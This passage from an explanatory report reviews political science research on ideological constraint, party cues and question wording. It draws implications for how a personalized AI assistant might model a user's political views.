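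The repeated questions make it possible to separate the terms. A person's answers on two different issues share only *θ*, so the correlations between issues show how much ideology matters. Two answers to the same question share both *θ* and *ν*, so any extra similarity between them must come from *ν*. *ε* captures the variation that doesn't repeat. Because the model assumes that the terms are independent, their variances sum to the total variance, and each can be expressed as a share of it.

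Averaged across issues, ideology accounted for 14 percent of the variation, idiosyncratic views for 42 percent and instability for 45 percent (the figures are rounded). Adding a second ideological dimension raised ideology's share to 24 percent and left instability unchanged, so the idiosyncratic share fell by the same amount that ideology's rose.

For personalization, this means that one ideological score explains about a seventh of the variation in a new answer, even if the score is exactly right. Knowing every stable view the person holds would explain about 55 percent. We can convert these shares into rates of correct guesses because two normally distributed quantities with correlation *r* fall on the same side of their averages with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. The results below assume that the public divides evenly on a typical issue.

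| Information about the user | Correlation with the new answer | Correct guesses of side, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 |
| One answer on a different issue | 0.14 | 54 |
| Exact position on one ideological dimension | 0.37 | 62 |
| Exact positions on two dimensions | 0.49 | 66 |
| One earlier answer to the same question | 0.55 | 69 |
| Every stable view | 0.74 | 77 |

(These rates are lower than in the earlier foreign aid example because those correlations were between yes-or-no answers, while these are between positions on a continuous scale.) A person's single, noisy answer to a question is a better guide to their later answer than perfect knowledge of their ideology would be. So an assistant would gain more from asking about an issue directly than from refining its estimate of how liberal the user is. Even after asking, it would guess the user's answer wrong about three times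 in ten only six weeks later.

Individual issues differed widely from these averages. Views on Medicare (public health insurance for older people), taxes, Social Security and health care were the most ideological. Views on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable, but other opinions hardly predicted them. An assistant would therefore have to ask about these subjects, but could then rely on the answer for a while. Views on labour unions were neither stable nor predictable. All the issues were prominent, and Lauderdale and colleagues expect views on obscure issues to be less stable.

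They also divided respondents at the median score on an eight-question test of political knowledge. Ideology accounted for 23 percent of the variation in the better-informed half and 12 percent in the other half, while instability accounted for 38 and 51 percent. Subtracting both shares from 100 leaves idiosyncratic shares of 39 and 37 percent, so knowing more about politics did not make people's stable views any less individual. The two halves also had different ideological dimensions. Opinions on guns and unions were the best predictors of other opinions among the less informed, but among the worst for the well informed. A model that learned which opinions go together from people who write about politics would probably use the wrong issues to predict the other opinions of many of its users.

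Ideology predicted state legislators' views far better than citizens' views. On the issues both groups were asked about, it accounted for 55 percent of the variation among legislators and 15 percent among citizens. Each person was interviewed only once, which is enough to estimate ideology but not to distinguish idiosyncratic views from unstable ones.

Two interviews can't separate noise from real changes of mind, so the 45 percent includes both. Lauderdale and colleagues think real change is a minor problem over six weeks and a larger one over longer periods. The 42 percent may also include answers that aren't real opinions. Someone who misreads a question the same way both times gives a stable answer that their other answers don't predict, and the model counts it as an idiosyncratic view.

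Some of the instability is in how far people want policy to move rather than in which direction. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged all the options on each side of the status quo, ideology's share rose to 20 percent and instability's share fell by the same amount. It is safer for an assistant to record that a user wants less immigration than to record the exact policy she chose.

Ideology can explain much more of people's average position across issues than of their position on any one issue. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) found that Americans' overall self-placement from liberal to conservative accounted for over 61 percent of the variance in a score that averaged their policy positions. This is compatible with a figure of 14 percent for single issues. Suppose a score adds up answers to ten questions, each with a variance of 1, of which ideology contributes 0.14. Ideology pushes all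 ten answers the same way, so it contributes 10² × 0.14 = 14 to the variance of the total. If the other influences are unrelated to one another, they contribute only 10 × 0.86 = 8.6. Ideology then explains 14 ÷ 22.6, or 62 percent, of the variance in the total, but only 14 percent of the variance in any one answer. *A Political Spectrograph* warns that weighting policies evenly may obscure important variation on individual ones.

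### Party platforms and unusual mixes of views

Low constraint would be a defect if it meant people contradicted themselves, and some do. A government can't raise spending, cut taxes and improve its budget balance at once. Yet Converse reported that Americans who wanted more welfare services tended to be more insistent than others on cutting taxes, even if that meant putting off important things. Unless they wanted to cut other spending, an assistant couldn't serve both wishes and would have to ask which mattered more.

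Few pairs of issues conflict in this way. A person can consistently want both strict gun laws and a ban on abortion, though no major American party offers the combination. Converse thought that political positions go together more for social reasons than psychological ones, and least for logical ones. One of his examples was the Shakers, an American religious community who dressed plainly, practised celibacy and withdrew from the world. They prized new technology and built a prototype of the washing machine, though a visitor who knew the Amish would have expected them to reject such things. Another example was the American campaign against alcohol, which by the 1960s seemed a natural cause for small-town Republicans. Eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left, whose arguments for it were just as good.

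On this view, a party's platform reflects an alliance among groups with different interests, and a voter who accepts only half of it isn't reasoning badly. Committed partisans would reply that the positions follow from a deeper principle, such as a belief about justice or human nature. Converse agreed that political elites experience their beliefs that way, and that such principles can hold a set of positions together. But people have combined positions in so many different ways that it is hard to believe logic requires any one combination.

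Broockman argued that researchers who summarise people with an ideological score confuse mixed views with moderate ones. A voter who wants a very liberal policy on health care and a very conservative one on immigration gets a score in the middle, although she would reject a compromise on either issue. A legislator who takes mildly conservative positions on both gets an extreme score for being consistent. In Broockman's surveys, about 30 percent of people chose one of the two most left-wing policies on a typical issue, but almost nobody's average answer was that far left. People with middle scores were no more likely than others to support moderate policies.

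These percentages depend on which policies the questionnaire presented as moderate or extreme, and Broockman acknowledged that the scales could be improved. The distinction doesn't depend on the percentages, and it matters for any assistant that stores a one-word summary of its user. If the summary is "moderate", the assistant may recommend a candidate who promises to compromise on health care and immigration, the two issues on which this voter least wants compromise.

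The same arithmetic affects judgments about politicians. Suppose five voters each hold three liberal and two conservative views, and on each issue three of the five take the liberal side. A politician who votes liberal on all five issues agrees with the majority every time, but an ideological scale would place her to the left of all five voters. Ahler and Broockman argue in *The Delegate Paradox* that polarized politicians can therefore be the best representatives of citizens with idiosyncratic views. They also found that only 30 percent of voters preferred candidates who shared their broad ideology to candidates who matched their particular mix of views. If people want the same from an assistant as from a politician, most would prefer one that matches their views issue by issue.

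### The dispute over moderates

In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) reached a much more favourable conclusion about how well ideology describes people's views. They analysed 285,485 responses to a large American election survey, most of them from 2012 to 2018, and used a mixture model to sort respondents into three types. They estimated that 73 percent belong to the first type, whose chance of agreeing with a policy depends on their place on a liberal-conservative line. Moderates of this type might oppose both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15 an hour, which gives them one liberal answer and one conservative one. An estimated 21 percent have genuine views that don't fit the line, and 6.5 percent answer at random.

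Fowler and colleagues tested the classification in several ways. In a survey with 133 policy questions, people the model had classed as moderates were the most likely to reject both proposed changes to the minimum wage, as real moderates should. On a separate set of questions the model had not used, the moderates were also less likely than liberals or conservatives to take positions that few people held. This last result contradicts Broockman's finding, and Fowler and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have mistaken inattentive respondents for moderates.

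In a reply also called *“Moderates”* (2025), Broockman and Lauderdale objected that the comparison between the types was unfair. People of the first type can fall anywhere along a line, but everyone of the second type must have the same probability of agreeing with any given policy, which makes the second type a single point. It could fit libertarians, who are conservative on the economy and liberal on social issues, or people with the opposite combination, but not both at once. Since a line passes near more people than a point does, the model usually assigns whoever is left out to the first type. Their liberal and conservative answers tend to cancel out, so they land near the middle of the line and look like moderates.

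To see how much this matters, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated a survey with 75 questions on 15 subjects and 5,000 respondents whose views on each subject were unrelated to their views on any other. The model classified three-quarters of these respondents as ideological. In another test, they simulated data in which everyone was of the same type and only the correlations between questions matched the real surveys. The model classified about the same share of people as ideological as it had in the real data. The 73 percent figure therefore can't be a reliable count of how many Americans think ideologically.

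The estimated share of people with genuine views that don't fit the line also fell from 32 percent in 2015 to 14 percent in 2017. Americans are unlikely to have changed that much in two years, so the mix of questions or respondents probably affects the estimate. But the reply doesn't show that real moderates are rare, and the minimum wage result is fairly direct evidence that some exist. Broockman and Lauderdale conclude only that the number of real moderates remains uncertain, and that settling it would take questions with several options, asked of the same people more than once.

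The dispute has limited bearing on how to design an assistant. Fowler and colleagues accept that a person's past answer to a question predicts their next answer better than their ideology does. Their figures also suggest that an ideological score is least useful for people in the middle. Among people of the first type, 94 percent of the most conservative third supported repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, compared with 48 percent of the middle third and 4 percent of the most liberal third. Knowing that a user belonged to the middle third would therefore predict their answer about as well as a coin toss.

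### Changing one view and observing the others

The evidence so far concerns static constraint. Coppock and Green tested dynamic constraint by changing people's minds on one issue and measuring whether their opinions on other issues also changed. They randomly assigned people to read one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. The pieces criticised government involvement in passenger rail, taxation, veterans' health care and finance. Everyone then answered four questions on each subject. The participants were 5,525 members of the public, recruited online in two samples, and 2,181 congressional staffers, journalists and other professionals whom Coppock and Green treated as an elite.

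If people reasoned from a general principle, an article about waste in veterans' hospitals should have made them somewhat more suspicious of government spending on trains. The articles moved opinion on their own subjects by 0.22 to 0.42 standard deviations on average, depending on the sample. On the other three subjects, the average effect was between −0.02 and 0.01. Across all the samples, the effect on other subjects was 1.4 percent of the effect on an article's own subject, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −8 to 6 percent. Follow-up interviews ten days and a month later showed no delayed change in views on the other subjects.

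Opinions on different subjects were much more strongly correlated in the elite sample (0.22 on average, against 0.06 and 0.00 in the public samples), but elite opinions didn't change together either. The estimate of how far they changed together is less precise for elites, with an interval from about −26 to 26 percent. Still, it suggests that even a user with consistent opinions may change one without changing the rest. If the user in the foreign aid example changed her mind about aid in May, the assistant should not change its guess about her view of defence.

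Readers could reasonably treat an article about trains as evidence only about trains, so Coppock and Green also tested more closely related issues. In one experiment, they showed people a graph that made income inequality appear to have risen steeply. This increased the share who believed inequality had risen by 23 to 26 percentage points, but had no clear effect on whether people thought the economic system was fair. In another, people became more willing to let employers refuse to hire gay men and lesbians when the question mentioned employers with deep religious convictions, but no more willing to excuse officials with religious objections from issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples. This second result is weaker evidence, because people who read the longer question may have answered a different question without changing their minds.

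Coppock and Green cite at least one exception in the wider literature, a field experiment in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed views on gay rights. They also acknowledge that the people an article persuades may be those whose opinions are least connected. People with tightly connected opinions may resist persuasion, so researchers can't observe whether changing one of their opinions would change others.

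If elites don't adjust their other views when one changes, it is puzzling that their views fit together so well. Coppock and Green suspect that other people criticise elites for being inconsistent. They found members of the public who wanted a smaller government with fewer services but more spending on education, and pointed out the inconsistency to a random half. On a scale from −1 (cut all five other programmes asked about) to 1 (increase them all), those people's answers then moved about 0.15 to 0.17 toward cuts. Politicians face this kind of criticism daily, but most voters rarely do. An assistant that pointed out its user's inconsistencies could have the same effect, and her views would then be easier to predict partly because the assistant had influenced them.

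### Changes over time and differences between countries

Converse's figures are almost seventy years old, and constraint in the United States has grown since then. In *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes*, Iannucci, Faqeeh and colleagues (2024) measured how much a person's opinion on one topic reveals about their opinions on several others at once, instead of comparing issues two at a time. In the American National Election Studies, they found that this alignment rose consistently over time and that party identification played a growing role. Most of the studies that Coppock and Green review also show more constraint than in Converse's day, though one shows growth only among the most politically interested and active. But correlations between issues are still weak compared with those among elites, and the 14 percent that Lauderdale and colleagues attributed to ideology comes from 2014,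 after much of this growth.

Closer agreement between people's answers and their party's platform doesn't necessarily mean they care about every part of it. In *Who Cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2022) note that some Americans who "strongly agree" with a party's policy may be paying lip service to it. They tested a survey method that limits how many strong answers people can give. Respondents received 100 credits to spend on votes for or against ten proposals. One vote on a proposal used 1 credit, two used 4 and three used 9, so someone who wanted to signal loyalty on all ten would soon run out. They also gave people tasks such as donating to a group that campaigns for gun control. On three of the six outcomes they measured, the votes distinguished people who cared a lot from people who cared little significantly better than agree-disagree answers did. An assistant that has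 only the agree-disagree answers could mistake a party's priorities for the user's.

Americans' political views may also be less constrained than those of people elsewhere. Coppock and Green cite research on France and a comparison of many countries as signs of this. More parties can give voters more combinations of views to choose from, but evidence from Finland, which has many parties, suggests that constraint there can depend on the timing of elections. *Polarization of Climate Politics Results from Partisan Sorting* (2020) examined which political messages Finnish Twitter users endorsed around a national election. After the vote, the alignment between most pairs of issues dropped to almost nothing, though climate and immigration remained closely linked. People who discuss politics on Twitter are not typical voters, and endorsing a message is not the same as answering a survey. Still,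 if an assistant learned during a campaign which of its user's opinions went together, most of those connections might be gone a few months later.

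## Experiments and case studies on party cues

Politicians may be the reason some opinions fit together during a campaign but not after it. An elite cue is a signal of where a party or politician stands, which people may use to form their own view. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the American political scientist John Zaller, gives the best-known account of how such cues shape survey answers. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller defended the core of that account but withdrew some of its larger claims.

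### The receive-accept-sample model

In Zaller's model, most people hold considerations rather than finished opinions. A consideration is any reason or feeling that can push an answer one way. To receive a political message, a person has to come across it and understand it, and people who follow politics closely receive more messages. People reject messages that clash with their leanings only if they notice the clash, and they often notice it because of who is speaking. Someone who pays little attention therefore receives few messages but accepts most of them, including some that contradict each other. When asked for an opinion, people sample the considerations that come to mind most easily, often recent ones, and answer according to their balance.

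People who pay more attention to politics are more likely to hear a message, but also more likely to recognise that it comes from the other side, so it may have most effect on those who pay moderate attention. Suppose a president argues for a war. Among the other party's supporters, the argument reaches 20 percent of the least attentive, 60 percent of the moderately attentive and 90 percent of the most attentive. If 80, 50 and 10 percent of those it reaches in each group accept it, it persuades 16, 30 and 9 percent of the three groups respectively.

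Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed American liberals became more supportive of the Vietnam War, while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller attributes this to the messages each group was receiving, since arguments for the war were prominent and arguments against it were only beginning to appear. If liberals had been forming their views independently, it would be hard to explain why the moderately informed first moved toward supporting the war.

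Zaller illustrates the sampling step with a man who wants government services but hates paying for them. Around 15 April, when American income tax is due, he says the government should cut services. A few months later, just after a news report about teachers losing their jobs, he says the opposite.

Suppose this man has ten considerations, six in favour of more services and four in favour of fewer, and he recalls three at random and goes with the majority. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 80 contain at least two reasons for more services, so he favours more services with probability 2/3. The chance that he gives the same answer on two occasions is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or 56 percent. Now suppose that in April his hatred of taxes, one of the four reasons for fewer services, always comes to mind, and he recalls two others at random from the remaining nine. He favours more services only if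 both of those support them, which has probability 6/9 × 5/8 = 5/12, or 42 percent. His more likely answer is now fewer services, although his ten considerations haven't changed. Someone with nine reasons for more services and one against would give the same answer every time, even in April, because at least two of any three he recalled would favour more services.

An assistant could estimate this man's six-to-four leaning by averaging his remarks, but only if he made them on varied occasions. If he mostly discussed public spending while doing his taxes, more remarks would make the assistant more confident in a wrong estimate.

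The model also explains why people who know the parties' positions have more stable views. People who know which side a message comes from mostly accept messages from their own side, so their considerations come to resemble the nine-to-one case. Because parties take positions on many subjects, this filtering also links people's views on subjects that have no logical connection. Zaller used a 1990 American survey to build two scales from 0 to 1, one from 27 economic questions and the other from 10 questions about traditional morality. Moving from one end of the economic scale to the other was associated with a difference on the morality scale of only 0.06 among the least informed people, compared with 0.67 among the best informed. Because each scale combines many questions, random measurement error is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

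### Zaller's revision

Zaller continued to think the model explains how people come to state party positions in surveys, but he later believed the book had overstated the importance of those statements. Many people join a party because of one issue or group they care about, and go along with the rest of its programme in exchange for allies. Zaller describes the resulting opinions as perhaps "more than non-attitudes, but less than real demands".

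The book had also neglected opinions that politicians can't easily shape. In 1963 President Kennedy privately expected the Vietnamese to drive the Americans out, but believed that voters would not re-elect a president who gave up territory to communists. Neither Kennedy nor his successor, Lyndon Johnson, tried to persuade Americans to accept that loss, presumably because both expected to fail. Researchers can observe only the cues that politicians choose to give. If politicians avoid positions their supporters would reject, studies of real events will make cues look more powerful than they are.

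Some of these opinions don't show up in surveys because people can't predict them. In 1988 only 18 percent of Americans said the United States should send troops if Saudi Arabia needed protection from Iran. Less than two years later Iraq invaded Kuwait and threatened Saudi Arabia, and more than 75 percent favoured sending troops. A profile that still used the 1988 answers would have been wrong about more than half the public, regardless of what the parties had said in between.

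### Experiments with parties and leaders

Experiments avoid the problem of politicians choosing their cues, because the researcher decides which cue each person sees. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, showed American students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus full medical insurance, housing subsidies and college tuition. The other paid $250, with few extras and a lifetime limit of 18 months. The report said either that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. Students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

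| Party supporting the plan | Plan | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Generous | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Democrats | Harsh | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Republicans | Generous | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Republicans | Harsh | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals preferred a harsh welfare plan from Democrats to a generous one from Republicans. In a second experiment, liberals whose reports mentioned no party preferred the generous plan (4.75 against 3.31), so they had relevant values and could apply them. Liberals whose reports included party labels again preferred the Democrats' harsh plan (5.00 against 3.20). Students who said they knew a lot about welfare were no less affected by the labels.

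In a third experiment, conservatives who saw party labels recalled about as many details as those who didn't, and reported reading just as closely. Cohen concluded from a fourth experiment that the labels changed what students thought the policy was like and which values they thought it served. For example, a Republican who hears that Republicans support a job training scheme may see it as helping people to help themselves rather than as giving money away.

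The students, however, attributed their views mainly to the plan's details and their own philosophy of government, whose influence they rated at 5.71 and 5.88 on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the influence of "what the typical Democrat or Republican believes" at 3.25. An assistant therefore can't find out whether a user is following her party simply by asking for her reasons.

These effects are very large, but the first experiment used data from only 72 students, whom Cohen had picked for their strong partisan views, and the plan was new to them. The experiment shows how committed partisans form an opinion on an unfamiliar proposal, but is weaker evidence that people give up opinions they already hold.

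In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) worked with eight Democratic legislators in one Midwestern state to test whether legislators' positions affect voters' existing opinions. They first surveyed each legislator's constituents about issues such as the minimum wage, marijuana and driving licences for undocumented immigrants. The legislators then wrote to randomly chosen constituents, on official letterhead, taking positions those people had not shared. A week later, Broockman and Butler asked for constituents' opinions again in a telephone survey with no apparent connection to the letters.

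In the first experiment, with one legislator, a letter made people about 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the position in it. In the second, seven legislators sent people one of three kinds of letter. One kind contained no position, another contained a position with a line or two of vague justification, and the third contained the same position with several paragraphs of argument. On a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree), the brief letters moved opinion by 0.039 and the long ones by 0.022. The effect of the long letters could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two effects, but nothing suggests that the arguments helped.

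The averages are small partly because many people didn't absorb the letters. The brief version made people only 11 percentage points more likely to identify the legislator's position correctly. If it changed opinions only among the people who learned the position from it, their average shift was 0.039 ÷ 0.108, or 0.36, more than a third of the way from disagreement to agreement. This figure is rough because a letter may also have persuaded people who then forgot whose position it was.

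Learning that a legislator disagreed with them did not seem to lower people's opinion of the legislator. Broockman and Butler could rule out a drop of more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the letters didn't mention a party, most recipients probably knew little about their legislator, and fewer than half of those in the first survey answered the second. The results show that people sometimes defer to an elected official, which is different from loyalty to a party.

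Researchers could use Donald Trump to study party loyalty directly because, as a candidate, he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues. BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?* describes an experiment in which Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Americans. Before giving their own views, some heard about Trump's liberal positions, such as his support for raising the minimum wage to over $10 an hour. Others heard about his conservative positions, and a third group heard nothing about him. Many people moved toward whichever position they heard. Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who knew less about politics were the most likely to follow him, even to liberal policies.

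Less informed people followed Trump more readily, yet in panel surveys it is people who know the parties' positions whose answers are more stable over time. The first step of Zaller's model suggests an explanation. People who pay little attention to politics often don't hear what a leader has said, but the survey told everyone. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* cites work by Hill and Huber (2019) showing that people move toward their party's position once they learn how each party voted in Congress. An assistant could unintentionally provide the same information, since its explanation of a bill may well include the party vote.

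### Whether cues crowd out arguments

In Cohen's experiments, the terms of the welfare plan hardly mattered to students who knew which party supported it. In other experiments, policy content mattered more. When Adam Berinsky asked 4,019 American adults about military intervention in South Korea, changing both parties' positions from opposition to support raised respondents' support by 12 to 22 percent. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely number of casualties moved support by 5 to 12 percent.

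*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) is the broadest test. It used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 current American policy issues, and examined whether a message persuaded people less when their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position influenced people, but the messages persuaded them about as much with it as without it. Rand's explanation, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, is that people treated the cue and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. The pattern held across a wide range of issues and demographic groups, and Brailey and Kelly reproduced the main results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*.

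This study is a better guide to everyday politics than Cohen's experiment with one invented welfare plan, though it tested arguments about a policy, whereas Cohen varied the policy itself. It also implies that a personalized assistant can't infer a user's view from her party's position alone, because any arguments she has heard will also have influenced her.

The effect of a party cue also varies by issue. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, notes that estimates differ substantially from study to study, which makes it hard to generalise from any of them. Researchers writing for LSE (2019) found that cues had less influence when people could easily see whether a policy was liberal or conservative. Guisinger and Saunders (2016) argue that in foreign policy the effect depends on how opinion on the issue was distributed beforehand, and that single-issue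 experiments hide this. A single measure of how closely a user follows her party would therefore probably overstate the party's influence on some issues and understate it on others.

### Parties and voters outside experiments

Panel surveys can help show whether voters choose politicians for their policies or adopt the policies of politicians they already support. If voters choose by policy, their policy views in the first interview should predict which politicians they later move toward. If they adopt politicians' policies, their support for a politician in the first interview should predict which policies they later move toward.

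In an early study, Alan Abramowitz examined how viewers responded to the 1976 televised debates between Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford. According to Broockman and Butler, he found that viewers tended to adopt their favoured candidate's position on unemployment insurance rather than change their opinion of the candidates to fit their earlier views on it. Gabriel Lenz later analysed similar panel surveys in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), which Zaller considers perhaps the strongest evidence that presidents and presidential candidates can lead their supporters on major issues. Such panels can't show whether supporters deferred to the leader or found the leader's arguments convincing, because real campaigns present voters with both the leader's position and the arguments for it.

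Lenz also found that people who adopted their party's position during a campaign did not base their vote on it in that election. Zaller cautions that this result covers a few cases over a short period, and that supporters may come to care about a new position later. Even so, the result suggests that an assistant could record a user's opinion accurately and still give it too much weight when comparing candidates.

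Priorities can reverse along with positions. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the budget deficit a very important problem in December 2007, when George W. Bush was president, but less likely in December 2011, when Barack Obama was. Both presidents were running deficits. The gap between the parties was widest among well-informed people, who generally have the most stable opinions in panel studies. These were two separate surveys, so they can't show how many individuals changed. Still, an AI assistant that had noted in 2007 that a Democratic user cared deeply about the deficit would have needed to check by 2011 whether that was still true.

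Evidence from northern Europe is mixed. In Finland, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa examined two structural reforms that cut back the welfare state and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms their own party had started (*Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*). The Norwegian study *Do voters follow?* interviewed people four times before, during and after their government's 2014 proposal to ban street begging. Party cues had a modest effect as the proposal gained attention, but voters did not automatically follow a party that changed its position, and supporters of different parties moved in the same direction. People may find it easier to form their own view of begging, which they can see on the street, than of a structural reform, though two cases are too few to establish this.

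Abortion in the United States is the clearest case of people resisting their party. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, whose results Zaller reports, used a panel interviewed in 1982 and again in 1997, a period in which the parties moved apart on the issue. Views on abortion were almost as stable as party loyalty, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 between the two interviews. The correlation between abortion views and party loyalty rose from 0.07 to 0.22, and from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed. Some of that rise came from people adopting their party's view. But women, who on average knew and cared more about the issue, were more likely to change party and keep their view. An observer in 1997 who saw a loyal partisan with her party's standard view on abortion might have concluded that she got the view from the party, when she had chosen the party because of it.

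### Shortcut or loyalty

A view people take from their party may still be their own, because following a party can be as sensible as following any other trusted adviser. The experiments also measure averages, and the legislators' letters did not change most opinions.

Suppose a voter thinks her party backs the policy that best serves her aims four times in five. On a bill she knows nothing else about, the odds are 4 to 1 that the party's side is the right one for her. She then reads an argument that she thinks doubles the odds for the other side, which cuts the odds for her party's side to 2 to 1. She still agrees with her party, but less confidently, which fits what Tappin, Berinsky and Rand observed. If the party now reverses itself and she trusts it as much as before, the odds that its old position is right for her are 1/4 × 1/2, or 1 to 8, so she should change sides at once. Someone who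 simply wanted to stand with the party would do the same, so a voter who follows a reversal might be trusting the party's judgment or just being loyal to it.

On learning that a policy doesn't do what she wanted, a person who uses the party as a shortcut should drop the view and trust the party less next time, while a loyal supporter should keep the view for as long as the party does.

LSE describes research in which Democrats followed their party to either side of a choice between sales and income taxes. Party cues influenced them less once they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from poorer people. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) tested the theory that people use party cues as a shortcut by varying how much people knew about a policy and how hard they thought about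 it. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), clear information about the policy made people rely less on party cues, while encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect. This suggests that many people follow their party because they lack information, and that they need facts about the policy more than a reminder to reflect.

Cohen's students fit the shortcut theory less well, because they had the terms of the plan in front of them and still followed their party. Zaller points out that most Republicans continued to support the Iraq War in 2003 and 2004, after it had become clear that the Bush administration's justification was factually wrong. Some of them may have had other reasons, but their continued support looks more like loyalty than the use of a shortcut. Both motives are probably common, and the same person may follow her party out of loyalty on one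 issue and because she lacks information on another.

For a stored profile, the difference matters most when a party changes its position. Take the user who wanted to cut foreign aid in March and increase it in May, and suppose her party's leader had made the same switch in April. If she uses the party as a shortcut, the assistant should keep the May remark and note that it depends on her trust in the party. If she then learns that the new aid programme doesn't reach the people she wanted to help, the assistant should treat the remark as out of date and ask her again.

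If she is loyal, bad news about the programme will probably not change her answer, but the leader's next switch will. Her party is then the lasting fact about her, and an assistant that matched her opinions would in effect repeat the party's current position back to her. If foreign aid is one of the few issues she cares about deeply, she may not have followed the leader at all. She would then still hold the view she expressed in March, and her party would be the entry most likely to be out of date. An assistant that automatically updated its record of her views whenever the party changed position would overwrite the opinion she was prepared to leave the party over.

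To find out which of these applies, the assistant could describe what a policy would do and ask for her view before mentioning where the parties stand. It would also help to know how she responded to an earlier reversal by her party, but parties rarely reverse themselves on any one issue, so the assistant would have no such record for most issues.

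## Experiments on how questions shape political answers

An assistant that asks for a user's view before naming the parties still has to describe the policy, and its description can shape her answer. Researchers study this by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. In the most extreme version, they ask about a policy that doesn't exist.

### Invented and obscure laws

In a survey around Cincinnati, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about repealing the "Public Affairs Act", a law the researchers had made up. According to Smith, 33 percent took a side. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, 26 to 31 percent gave an opinion.

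Fewer people give an opinion when interviewers offer "don't know" as an answer, as in the 1978 General Social Survey experiment. On ordinary issues, Schuman and Presser found that offering it typically raised the share who chose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. A rise that large would eliminate most of the opinions that a third of respondents gave on the invented act. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick tested three more invented issues in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (1986) and concluded that people answer largely because the form of the question and the handling of "don't know" pressure them to. People may be under similar pressure when an assistant asks for their opinion, but not when they volunteer it.

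Many of the people who gave an opinion on the Monetary Control Act, one of the obscure bills, supported it because they thought it was a measure against inflation, though it dealt with bank regulation. Smith expects such answers to correlate with people's other views and to be somewhat consistent over time, so giving the same answer when asked again doesn't prove that someone had heard of the law. If a user told an assistant that she supported the act, the assistant would learn that she wanted lower inflation, but nothing about her view of bank regulation.

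People who say "don't know" may also have more of a view than they seem to. Across 15 policy questions in the 1956 American election study, about 60 percent of the responses that took no side came from people who said they had no opinion, and another 34 percent came from people who were unsure or thought it depended. An assistant could reasonably record no view on the issue for the first group, but people in the second may have reasons on both sides that it should take into account.

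### Different words and different orders

Since the 1980s, the US General Social Survey has asked some people whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others the same question about "assistance to the poor". Kenneth Rasinski (1989) reported the results for 1984 to 1986 in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*. Each year, 20 to 25 percent said "too little" about welfare, and 63 to 65 percent said it about assistance to the poor. The survey assigned the wordings at random, so at least roughly 40 percent of people would have answered the two versions differently.

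Much of this gap could reflect a difference in meaning, like the one between "foreign aid" and food for poor countries. To many Americans, "welfare" suggests particular cash benefits, and often waste or people who could work but don't. "Assistance to the poor" can include food, medical care and job training. An assistant should therefore store the question's wording along with the user's answer.

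Other wording changes shift people's answers without changing the policy. In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 75 percent of Americans with an opinion said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 54 percent said it should forbid them. Not allowing a speech means forbidding it. "Forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" can sound like approval, but a user who asked an assistant to help her vote on such a law would be voting on the same law under either wording.

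The order of questions can affect answers even when the wording stays the same. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 37 percent said yes, compared with 73 percent when people had already been asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller gap, 55 versus 75 percent. Asking about American reporters first probably reminded people of fairness, which fits Zaller's idea that people answer from the considerations that come to mind. Fairness is relevant to the question, so the answers people gave after being reminded of it aren't obviously less genuine.

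These results don't fit well with the idea that people without settled views answer at random. Smith points out that someone with no understanding of a topic and no feeling about it would guess the same way regardless of the previous question. A person whose answer changes with the wording must be responding to something in it. These effects also aren't limited to people who know little. Schuman and Presser usually found no link between the size of an effect and people's education or interest in politics, although adding an explicit counterargument tended to sway less educated people more.

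### Preferences built during the question

Psychologists have a broader account of such effects, which began with experiments on gambling. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people often choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. Consider two bets much like theirs:

- Bet A gives a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1.
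- Bet B gives a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

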